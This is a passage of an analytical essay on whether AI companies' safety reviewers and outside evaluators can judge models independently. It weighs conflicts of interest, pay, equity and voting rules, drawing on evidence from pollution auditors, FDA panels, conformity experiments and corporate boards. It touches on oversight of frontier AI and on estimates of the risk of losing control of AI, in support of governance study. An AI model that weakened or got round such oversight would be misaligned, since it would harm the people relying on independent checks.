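The letter has five conditions. Evaluators must be meaningfully independent, so AI companies can't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. A company should bring in several organizations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements. Evaluators must be able to publish their methods and evidence, with only limited and temporary redactions, and to speak to the company's board without the company filtering what they say. They need protection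 from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. They should also have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees and be able to talk privately with staff.

OpenAI's program does reasonably well on the number of organizations, and Transluce's channel to the SSC is close to the letter's request on boards. The program plainly falls short on access and private conversations. On retaliation, an evaluator may keep its funding after a harsh report, but OpenAI can still decide not to renew the evaluator's access.

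In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the trouble starts with who the evaluators are. He traced connections among the Forum's members, AI companies, and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities, and evaluators. He asks how readers would feel about a similar arrangement with oil or tobacco companies.

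People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, its 19-page standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment question covers only people who work for the company and the evaluator at the same time. Someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it could answer "no".

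He cites METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, during which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. He also cites a METR researcher who was credited on a report evaluating OpenAI soon after leaving the company, which the report's checklist didn't mention. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

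Job talks are a particularly clear example of hope after appointment. Even an evaluator with no prior loyalty to Anthropic, chosen by METR with great care, could lose the chance of a job there by writing a harsh report. METR disclosed the talks in a list published with the assessment, which is Bak-Coleman's evidence for them. He also quotes an internal METR test that is more demanding than the checklist. Under that test, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if it published every detail of a conflict.

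Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but they have to guess by how much, and Anthropic's redactions left them less evidence for that guess. METR could have kept the evaluator from helping to reach the conclusions while the talks lasted. American heart associations have a similar rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects.

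None of Bak-Coleman's examples shows that a tie changed a finding. NPR reported that METR's assessment of Anthropic raised concern about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful AI, and that some people called for new regulation, which was hardly good publicity for the company. Bak-Coleman is careful to base his case on structure and public trust, not on anyone's motives. He is right about the employment question on those narrower grounds, and the Forum could fix the problem by adding a few lines to the checklist.

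Banning everyone with a recent tie would be worse. Most people who know how to examine a training run learned it at an AI company or from someone who did. A strict four-year rule for all evaluators would leave few of them, and their replacements would rely more on OpenAI's staff to explain what they were looking at.

### Paul Christiano's seat

Paul Christiano's appointment at OpenAI suggests that companies sometimes invite people who disagree with them. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that Christiano, a well-known researcher on keeping AI under human control, was joining the board of its foundation and would serve on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Ammon News's report of the announcement matches Christiano's own account of the appointment.

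In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these estimates were subjective. He wrote that companies should slow development as necessary. He also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior and results they can verify.

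This is a counterexample to the simplest version of the selection argument. He joined after Altman became chief executive, so Coles and colleagues would count him as a co-opted director. Their measure may work across thousands of directors and still be wrong about him.

But the appointment is less surprising on a closer look. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop one of its main training methods there. He thinks the company could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and he agreed with much of a recent post on self-improving AI by OpenAI's chief scientist. Someone who thought OpenAI should close might not have been offered the seat, and would probably have declined it. The board was also choosing under unusual pressure, six days after the release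 of Astra and soon after the Hugging Face incident. And the board, not management, forms the SSC, so the case is weak evidence of whom Altman would pick for the SAG.

The SSC had four members in 2025. If Christiano is now one of five, he needs two others to form a majority. He may have more influence through his questions than through his vote, especially since the committee will receive Transluce's full report and he has the background to read it critically.

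His public statement could keep him from drifting toward approval, because people tend to defend positions they have committed to, as in Tetlock and colleagues' experiments. A director who has published his estimate of the risk would be embarrassed to lower it without new evidence, although the same habit might make him slow to accept good evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI doesn't publish the SSC's votes, so outsiders can't compare what he does on the committee with what he wrote before he joined it.

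## Whether generous pay buys agreement

Even a fairly chosen reviewer may think about her pay when she votes. The amount matters, but so do where the money comes from, whether the company can stop paying her, and whether she gets richer when the company does.

Suppose an outside reviewer receives a fee *w* each year and could earn *u* in the same hours elsewhere. She expects to serve *n* more years, and an objection raises the chance that she loses the seat by *d*. The expected cost of objecting is then

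*d* × *n* × (*w* − *u*).

The table below uses invented figures for a reviewer who could earn $50,000 elsewhere and expects to spend three more years in the role. If the company can decline to renew her, objecting raises the chance of non-renewal by 30 percentage points.

| Fee | Terms | Expected cost of objecting |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 a year | Renewable each year | $9,000 |
| $200,000 a year | Renewable each year | $135,000 |
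| $200,000 a year | Guaranteed for all three years | $0 |

The larger fee makes an objection fifteen times as expensive if terms are renewable, but it adds nothing to the cost of objecting if the company can't withdraw it.

A large guaranteed fee might even make a reviewer bolder. If she also earns $40,000 a year consulting for the company, and an objection has a 30% chance of ending that work, her expected loss from objecting is $12,000 whatever the fee. That is 20% of her combined income if the fee is $20,000, but only 5% if it is $200,000. American federal judges have similar protection because the Constitution forbids Congress to cut their salaries while they are in office.

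Even with the guarantee, a reviewer may feel grateful to the company for her pay, and one who owns shares in it still loses money if her objection delays a launch and the share price falls. An employee on OpenAI's SAG also has more to lose than the outsider in the table, because her whole salary is at stake.

### The pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on how pay affects reviewers' honesty took place among textile mills and other factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years, as they report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

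Since 1996 a court order had required heavily polluting plants there to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the air and wastewater. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could take away the license of one who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and the proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all of them.

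The researchers randomly assigned about half of the trial's 473 plants to a new system. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor chosen at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

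Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old system. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the repeat checks found 59% over it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, where a report would attract little attention, but only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

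Under the new system, the share of readings reported falsely fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some auditors still adjusted their numbers. Auditors reported 39% of soot and dust readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to act on honest reports of extreme pollution. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over it.

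Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at the other plants they audited, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors. The studies of company boards couldn't separate selection from incentives as cleanly.

### Why the trial can't isolate pay

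Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the repeat checks together. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and some parts might not work alone. For example, a plant that can still choose its auditor can look for a lenient one, even if a pool pays the auditor.

The higher fee was also less generous than it looks. It was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but an auditor who began measuring properly would have spent about 26,000 more. On average, honest work under the new system was slightly less profitable than dishonest work under the old one. Extra money alone also did not make firms more honest, because the firms that earned it reported less truthfully for their ordinary clients.

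The terms of payment may have mattered apart from the amount. When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution at the affected plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, although the average fee stayed the same. But the researchers didn't randomize the timing of the bonuses, so something else that changed that season could explain the rise.

Raising auditors' pay without checking their work would probably do little, since an auditor could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant being audited. In a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

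The trial supports having someone other than the reviewed party choose and pay the reviewer. It provides much weaker evidence about how large the payment should be. An AI company could copy only part of the trial. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests behind a Safeguards Report, just as the engineering colleges could measure soot again, but nobody can check by measurement whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

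### Directors who earn more than expected

Studies of company directors come closer to testing whether the amount of pay matters. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, newspapers reported that each of its directors had received $380,619 that year, the seventh-highest figure in the United States. In *CEO Compensation, Director Compensation, and Firm Performance*, Brick, Palmon and Wald (2005) asked whether well-paid directors become reluctant to "rock the boat".

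The researchers used data on more than a thousand American companies from 1992 to 2001. Directors of large, volatile, research-heavy companies have harder jobs and tend to earn more, so the researchers predicted each board's pay from such features and treated the difference between actual and predicted pay as excess. Where directors earned 10% more than predicted, the chief executive earned about 2% more, or roughly $80,000. The company's shares also did worse over the following year, by about 1% in one version of the analysis and 0.6% in another.

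An extra 10% was about $6,700 per director, too little to have directly lowered a large company's value by 1%. Brick and colleagues see the extra pay as a symptom of a board whose members and chief executive look after one another. If it had instead reflected difficult work that the data missed, they would have expected slightly better returns.

That argument overlooks that a company heading for trouble may have to pay more to persuade anyone to join its board, and its shares would then do badly even if the directors were strict. Comparing each company with itself over time removes permanent differences between companies, but not differences in their prospects, which can change from year to year. The result was also weaker for accounting profits, where it didn't hold up once the researchers added years after 1999.

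The study did not include records of how directors voted, so it provides indirect evidence that pay buys agreement. It also concerns excess pay, and a reviewer can earn a very high salary without being overpaid if the work is hard and few people can do it.

### Drug advisers with one client or several

The FDA's advisory committees do vote. These panels of outside experts advise the agency on questions such as whether to approve a drug, and the agency makes the final decision. Some of the experts have earned money from the drug's sponsor (the company seeking approval) or its competitors.

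Pham-Kanter (2014) compared these interests with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The link between interests and votes depended on whether a member had ties only to the sponsor. Her results are odds ratios, so the last column of the table converts them to percentages, assuming that members with no ties voted for the sponsor 60% of the time.

| Member's financial ties | Odds of a vote for the sponsor, relative to no ties | Votes for the sponsor |
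|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Sponsor only, on its advisory board | 4.97 | 88% |

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2016) reports that members who owned a stake in only the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, were more likely to support it. Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were slightly less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties, but this difference could easily be chance.

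This fits the calculation about renewable fees. An expert with several clients can lose one and still have work, so *u* is high and she loses little by objecting. She may also consider the interests of another client, which could be hurt if a rival's drug is approved.

But the contrast between one client and several is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range of about 0.8 to 1.75 for members with ties to both sides, which includes the estimate of 1.49 for members with ties to the sponsor alone. The advisory-board result is stronger but very imprecise, with a range of about 1.6 to 15. A sponsor may also invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already like the drug, in which case the money didn't cause their votes.

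In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether committee members' financial ties affect their votes. The results were much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. The odds of favorable testimony were three to six times as high for speakers with financial ties as for those without. But these speakers chose to appear, and people who like a drug are more likely both to work with its maker and to speak up for it.

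When a panel is closely split, a modest difference in how members with financial conflicts vote can change the verdict. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* describes a review of three cancer immunotherapies in which some panelists were allowed to vote despite a financial conflict. Those panelists voted to keep the drugs' disputed uses on the market more than three-quarters of the time, compared with two-thirds for the other panelists. Without their votes, one of the six outcomes would have been different.

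An AI company's own staff are like an extreme version of the sponsor-only group, because nearly all their income comes from the company whose model they judge, whereas the drug advisers had university or hospital jobs to go back to.

### What AI reviewers earn

Little public information exists about the pay of people who review AI risk. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025). The job included testing for dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed more safeguards. Whoever took it would therefore have helped produce the evidence that the SAG reads, at least until OpenAI split up the Preparedness team in August 2026. The salary was for this full-time job, not for a seat on the SAG, whose members' pay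 remains unknown.

A salary of $550,000 may put less pressure on its recipient than most people expect. Someone who can run these tests could probably earn a similar amount at a rival, so *w* − *u* could be small. A reviewer on $150,000 with no other offers might be more afraid of losing her job.

Equity is a bigger worry than salary. Anthropic closed its public offering on November 20 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied that price by the number of shares underlying staff options and stock units, then divided the total by about 5,300 employees to get an average of $43.9 million each. This is before tax and before the price employees must pay to use their options, and there must be very large differences between early and recent hires. There is no separate figure for safety staff.

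If a delayed launch lowered the share price by 1%, the average employee would lose about $439,000 on paper, or four-fifths of the base salary in OpenAI's advertisement. The people who make Anthropic's decisions probably have far more at stake. Its chief executive and Jared Kaplan, its choice for Responsible Scaling Officer, are both founders. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO* that the founders were selling $1.75 billion of their shares in the offering.

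Owning shares doesn't always give a reviewer a reason to approve a launch, since a disaster would lower the price too. Suppose a delay lowers the price by 2% and a serious accident lowers it by 50%. A reviewer who thought only about her shares would approve a model if the chance of an accident were below 4%, because a 4% chance of a 50% loss is an expected loss of 2%. Owning more shares wouldn't change this cutoff, but it would make her more tempted to use it. The calculation leaves out harm to everyone who doesn't own shares, and 4% is much too high if the accident could kill thousands of people.

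Brick and colleagues would expect large shareholdings to make company directors more careful, because directors' job is to protect shareholders. A risk committee also has to protect people outside the company, so the usual argument for paying directors in shares doesn't apply to its members.

### What a listing changes

A listing lets employees sell their shares, and a reviewer who can sell before an accident has less reason to fear one. If she expects to have sold before half of the possible accidents, her cutoff in the example rises from 4% to 8%. A lock-up, a period after the listing when insiders may not sell, has the opposite effect. It also makes a brief fall in the share price matter less to her. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering longer lock-ups than usual.

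On the other hand, a stock market listing can make employees less dependent on the company. An employee can sell shares she already owns outright without the company's help, and a reviewer with $10 million in the bank can afford to be fired. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives an idea of how many people are now in a similar position. But unvested shares, which she will receive only if she stays, continue to tie her to the company. If $2 million of them are due over the next two years and objecting adds five percentage points to her chance of losing her job before she receives them, objecting has an expected cost of $100,000.

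Employees who no longer need the job can also leave. Palazzolo raised this possibility in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day trading began. If the doubters leave first, the listing will have made reviewers braver but also reduced the number of people willing to object.

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, reported in August that the company's finance chief had told staff to expect a listing by 2027. Staff have already had some chances to sell their shares. Сарычева, in *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*, reported that OpenAI had bought $7 billion of employees' shares at a valuation of $852 billion. But a private company can usually decide when such sales happen and who may take part, which gives it an influence over staff that a listed company lacks.

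The months before a listing may be the worst time to ask a shareholder to stop a launch, because a disappointing product could lower the opening price. But OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra only weeks after staff had heard the timetable, so the prospect of a listing doesn't always prevent a delay, at least when the company's leaders make the decision.

These arrangements would be unusual under the FDA's rules. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), federal law generally bars advisers from meetings that could affect their own financial interests. The agency can waive the rule if the interest is too small to matter or if its need for the adviser's expertise is great enough. At 17 recent meetings of the committees that review opioids, with about 29 invited members each, the FDA excluded members 15 times and granted one financial waiver. The rule is manageable when conflicts are rare,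 but if OpenAI applied it to the SAG, every member with shares would need a waiver to discuss a major launch.

### Reviewers who work for nothing

Refusing to pay reviewers would prevent a fee from influencing them, but it would probably make the reviews worse. Under the old audit system in Gujarat, plants paid auditors less than the work cost, and auditors skipped the work. An unpaid reviewer with a demanding job might, without any dishonesty, read only the summary of a Safeguards Report and trust the rest.

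Schuett and colleagues point out that checking a company's risk management takes very specific expertise, which most members of an ethics board won't have, and more time than a part-time board may have. They also warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board. An unpaid committee that reviews models only briefly could therefore be worse than no committee.

Suppose a paid reviewer has time to find 80% of serious problems, and an unpaid one finds 50% and objects to all of them. The unpaid reviewer would object to more problems only if pay led the paid reviewer to stay silent about more than three-eighths of those she found. That much silence is possible, but a lot to assume. No study appears to compare paid and unpaid reviewers on the same cases.

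Low pay doesn't guarantee objections either, as the directors of the Israeli state-linked companies showed.

A reviewer who takes no money from the company may get it from somebody else. FDA panels include patient and consumer representatives to give the public's view. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined whether drug companies fund the advocacy groups in which these representatives are active. They note that the FDA has scrutinized such ties less than those of its scientists. An AI company that invited volunteers could have the same problem if their salaries came from a rival, an investor or a campaign group. Volunteers rich enough to need no salary may own shares in AI companies.

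Paying reviewers properly through a third party avoids most of these problems. Several AI companies could contribute to a common pool, and an outside body could set the fees and assign the reviewers, as the researchers did in Gujarat. A reviewer would then depend on no single company, like the drug advisers with several clients. The companies would have to show unreleased models to people who also review their competitors, and they may find that harder to accept than the cost.

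## Whether open votes silence doubters

A reviewer with secure pay may still keep quiet if everyone else seems satisfied. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s, mostly with tasks far easier than judging an AI model. Researchers have also studied a few real committees that changed who could hear or read each member's views.

### Judging lines among strangers

The psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of young men which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who did the task alone almost never got it wrong. Only one man in each group was a real participant. The others worked for Asch, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the participant answered. On those trials, the 123 real participants gave a wrong answer 36.8% of the time.

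In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) reported that participants made only about a quarter as many errors when one other person disagreed with the majority and gave the right answers. Disagreement helped even when the dissenter was wrong. When one of Asch's helpers chose a line that was further off than the majority's choice, participants' errors fell to 9%.

The first objection on a committee may matter more than any later one. Suppose four of nine reviewers privately doubt that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to speak up first. Nobody will object in 66% of meetings. If one doubter does speak up, and this raises the other three's chances of doing so to 60% each, at least one of them will also object 94% of the time.

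Asch also had some participants write down their answers while everyone else spoke, and their errors fell by about two-thirds. Fear of looking foolish can't easily explain the remaining errors, since the group never learned what these participants wrote. Those who still erred probably took the majority's answer as evidence, which is called informational influence.

Deutsch and Gerard (1955) found a much smaller benefit from anonymity in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Their anonymous participants sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights showed what the others had supposedly answered. They made about six errors on average, compared with about seven for people who answered face to face. Errors roughly doubled, to about twelve, when the researchers told anonymous participants that they were a team and that the most accurate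 teams would win theater tickets. Participants made far fewer errors if they wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's, even on a sheet they would throw away.

The two experiments differ on how much of the conformity comes from fear. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* identifies a weakness in this way of separating the two kinds of influence. Researchers usually put different people in the public and private groups, and someone who answers privately while everyone else answers aloud may react to that odd arrangement. Asch's two-thirds is therefore at best a rough guide to what a secret ballot would achieve.

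The basic conformity effect is better established. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite a meta-analysis by Bond and Smith that found an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications. Bond and Smith also found that conformity in American studies had declined since the 1950s and was higher in more collectivist countries.

Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern in 2021, using five confederates in each group. They paid about half the participants one Swiss franc for every correct answer, on top of a flat 20 francs. These participants gave the group's wrong answer 25% of the time, compared with 33% for those who weren't paid for correct answers.

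The payment was tiny, and other experiments have produced conflicting results. In one that Franzen and Mader describe, Baron, Vandello and Brunsman offered $20 to the most accurate participants in an eyewitness task. The prize cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. Perhaps people who badly want to be right but doubt their own eyes rely more on others. Judging whether safeguards are adequate is hard, so rewarding reviewers for accuracy could make them copy one another more.

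### From lines to expert judgment

Most questions before a risk committee don't have an answer that anyone can check, as the length of a line does. Franzen and Mader also asked their participants five political questions, after the confederates had all answered "yes" or all answered "no". When the group said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the group said the opposite. The average difference across the five questions was 38 percentage points. Unlike a reviewer who has spent two weeks on a Safeguards Report, however, participants may not have thought much about the questions beforehand.

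The participants were also students who didn't know one another. Colleagues could be easier to contradict, because they already respect one another, or harder, because they have to keep working together. A 2019 replication listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* suggests they are harder to contradict. Political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

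Experts on a committee can ask each other to explain their answers, which Asch's participants couldn't do. But discussion doesn't necessarily protect a doubter. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, studied people's views on a local political issue. Franzen and Mader report that 38% of those who discussed the issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information against their view. Mallinson and Hatemi had only 58 participants, and some may have changed their minds because they heard a good argument.

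The biggest difference between Asch's line experiments and a real committee is that Asch arranged for the majority to be wrong. On a real committee, the majority is often right, and a member who gives way to it may improve the verdict. The experiments show that people will sometimes publicly endorse an answer they can see is false, even when the only penalty is standing out. They can't show how often experts do this, or whether it makes approval more likely. Committees making real decisions provide better evidence on both questions.

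### Hearing the earlier votes

Members of the FDA's advisory committees used to vote aloud in turn, starting with a member the chair picked, and each explained the vote before the next member spoke. On August 1, 2007, the committees switched to simultaneous voting by electronic button. After the tally, each member now states how he or she voted and why. Because colleagues, the agency and the public still learn how each member voted, the switch can be used to study the effect of hearing earlier votes but not the effect of secrecy.

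Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the switch from sequential to simultaneous voting to estimate how often committee members had copied one another. If members herded under the old rules, a vote would depend partly on the votes before it, and this dependence should disappear when everyone votes at once. Their model has two types of member. An "expressive" member votes on her own reading of the evidence, while a "herd" member also considers the votes so far. An earlier version of the paper, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), drew on more than ten thousand individual votes.

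Newham and Midjord estimated that around half the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. But only 9% of the sequential votes were herd votes, in which a panelist actually did this. The second figure is lower because a willing panelist has no one to copy if she votes first, and no reason to change her vote if the earlier voters agree with her.

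On a panel of twelve, 9% is about one vote. One copied vote rarely changes the verdict, but it can easily turn an 11–1 vote into a 12–0 vote. An agency that uses the tally to check for doubts would then wrongly conclude that nobody had any.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 committee meetings from 1999 to 2016. Each voting system was in use for about half of that period. After the switch, unanimous votes became much rarer, but the committees didn't become less willing to recommend drugs.

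| | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 45% | 26% |
| Drugs that the committee recommended | 67% (78 of 116) | 72% (155 of 215) |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn over safety or effectiveness | 8.6% (6 of 70) | 3.4% (5 of 145) |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later received one | 33% (14 of 43) | 9% (6 of 68) |

The second row, the most relevant to approval bias, shows that approvals rose slightly when members stopped hearing earlier votes, though the change could be chance. If hearing those votes had mainly pushed doubters toward "yes", approvals should have fallen. Sequential voting on these panels seems to have exaggerated agreement toward both approval and rejection. At an AI company, the influence might more predictably favor approval, because the first person to speak will often want the launch.

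The paper also challenges the idea that copying explains most of the fall in unanimity. It argues that members who can't wait to see how others vote have to ask them beforehand what they think. After the switch, the share of questions that named another member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and members' speaking time became more equal. Discussions also became broader, as measured by how widely the meanings of their words were spread. In the paper's analysis, this broader discussion accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimity, and the estimate for the rest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

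If so, the voting rule affects a committee hours before the vote. A quiet specialist is more likely to mention an awkward result if her colleagues have a reason to ask her about it.

The last two rows of the table give only limited evidence of better decisions. The difference between six withdrawals and five could be due to chance. The difference in boxed warnings, the FDA's strongest kind, is harder to dismiss, but the older drugs had been on the market longer, so there was more time for problems to appear. Every committee switched on the same day, so there was no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules during these years. The researchers adjusted for members' conflicts when they studied unanimity, but they couldn't adjust for everything else that changed.

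Hearing others speak can affect how members vote even when they all vote at once. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined a panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005. Members seated later in the speaking order were more likely to end up in the minority, including at meetings with simultaneous votes. If late speakers had simply copied earlier ones, they would have joined the majority. Perhaps early speakers decided what the panel discussed and persuaded other members, while late speakers had too little time to do so. The study covered only split votes, so it leaves out any meeting where all the doubters gave in.

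### A central bank's discussions on the record

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the United States, has long published its members' votes by name. Until 1993, though, most members believed no word-for-word record of their discussions survived. That autumn they learned that staff had kept transcripts going back to the 1970s, and the committee agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. The votes were as visible as before, so the change shows what happens when people know outsiders will eventually read their arguments.

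In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to analyze the transcripts from before and after the change. They compared newer members with long-serving ones, on the theory that newer members would react more strongly because they have more of a reputation left to build.

The newer members seem to have prepared harder, since they covered more topics and referred to more data when the committee discussed the state of the economy. But they also took less part in the back-and-forth about what to do, which fits a fear of saying something foolish on the record. Newer members gained influence overall, as measured by how much others later took up their topics, so Hansen and colleagues' evidence somewhat favors openness.

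Meade and Stasavage (2008) found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair's interest-rate proposals once they knew about the transcripts.

Both findings could be true of an AI company's committee. A reviewer who knows that others will read her comments may study the Safeguards Report more carefully and then decide not to mention a half-formed worry. Her silence could do harm, because early signs of danger are often vague. Neither study shows whether interest-rate decisions improved. The Federal Reserve's chair also couldn't fire members who disagreed with him, and a transcript published five years later is much less frightening than notes the chief executive will read the same day.

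### Directors who object in public

Chinese listed companies come closer to that situation. From late 2004, the stock exchanges required them to disclose when an independent director voted against a proposal or declined to support it. The chair, the controlling shareholder and investors could all see who had objected.

Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) studied these votes from 2004 to 2012 in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*. They compared directors on the same board who faced the same proposals, so differences between companies couldn't explain the results. Younger directors and those with more reputation at stake were more likely to dissent. Directors who dissented eventually gained more seats on other boards, and regulators were less likely to penalize them. As in Levy's model, a visible objection could make a director look good.

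Ma and Khanna's study of Chinese boards, however, found that dissent clustered around the time the director or the chair left. Together, the studies suggest that directors often objected when they had little left to lose at their own company, and that other companies later rewarded them for it. The rewards may partly reflect ability, because a director who spots a bad deal would probably have done well anyway.

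SAG members' individual views aren't public, so no such outside audience can reward them, but their managers may know exactly what they said.

### Skating judges whom nobody could identify

The best evidence against secret votes comes from figure skating. After scandals over judges trading votes at the 1998 and 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. It hoped this would make deals harder, since judges could not confirm that their partners had kept them.

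In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Zitzewitz measured how much skaters gained from having a judge of their own nationality on the panel, whether through that judge's favoritism or through vote trading. This advantage increased slightly after judging became anonymous. Reporters and fans could no longer identify biased judges, which seems to have at least canceled out any benefit from disrupting vote trades. The International Skating Union ended anonymous judging in 2016.

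The reform changed other parts of the scoring system too, so anonymity may not have caused the increase. Still, the result is a warning, because critics of open voting tend to overlook reviewers who, like a judge who wants her own country's skater to win, have a bias to hide rather than an honest opinion they are afraid to give. In an AI risk review, secrecy helps a reviewer who believes a model is dangerous but fears her boss, but it also helps one who believes the same thing and votes for the launch because she owns shares.

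An AI company could have some reviewers who would approve a dangerous model out of fear and others who would do it for money, or one reviewer with both motives. Nobody has measured the size of either group, but suppose 20% of members would approve the model out of fear and 5% for money. If secret voting stops all the fearful members from approving it and doubles the number who approve it for money, the share approving for either reason falls from 25% to 10%. If instead 5% start out fearful and 20% are motivated by money, the share rises from 25% to 40%.

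### Three audiences for an objection

A vote can be open to some people and secret from others. A reviewer might worry about her colleagues' opinion of her, about the managers who control her job, or about the public, and each group can learn her position at a different time.

| Body | Other members | Managers or appointers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA panels since 2007 | Learn each vote after the tally | Learn each vote | Learns each vote |
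| Federal Open Market Committee since 1993 | Hear the discussion | Learn each vote | Learns the votes soon and reads the discussion after five years |
| Skating judges after the reform | No official way to know | No official way to know | Doesn't know |
| OpenAI's SAG | Presumably hear the discussion | Not specified; some could attend or read the record | Doesn't know |

If the people who want a launch can see who objects and outsiders can't, the SAG may well have the worst combination, because an objector faces any backlash from colleagues without getting public credit. Publishing members' views would let outsiders see who objected, but it could also expose employees to angry customers or investors and give attackers details of a model's weaknesses. Hiding members' views from managers would prevent the backlash, but the people who have to act on an objection usually need to question whoever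 made it.

Votes are also hard to keep secret in a small committee. If nine members vote by secret ballot and all reject a launch, everyone knows how everyone voted. If they approve it eight to one and only one member spoke against it, the others can infer that the dissenting vote was hers. Secrecy best protects members who have said nothing, but the committee needs to hear their reasons.

### Anthropic's question to its staff

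No AI company has published a comparison of what its reviewers say in public and in private. The closest thing to one is the survey that METR criticized, in which Anthropic's staff had to judge a model their employer had built.

According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, none of the 16 Anthropic employees who responded to a survey in early 2026 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But their estimates of how much it boosted their own productivity varied from 30% to 700%.

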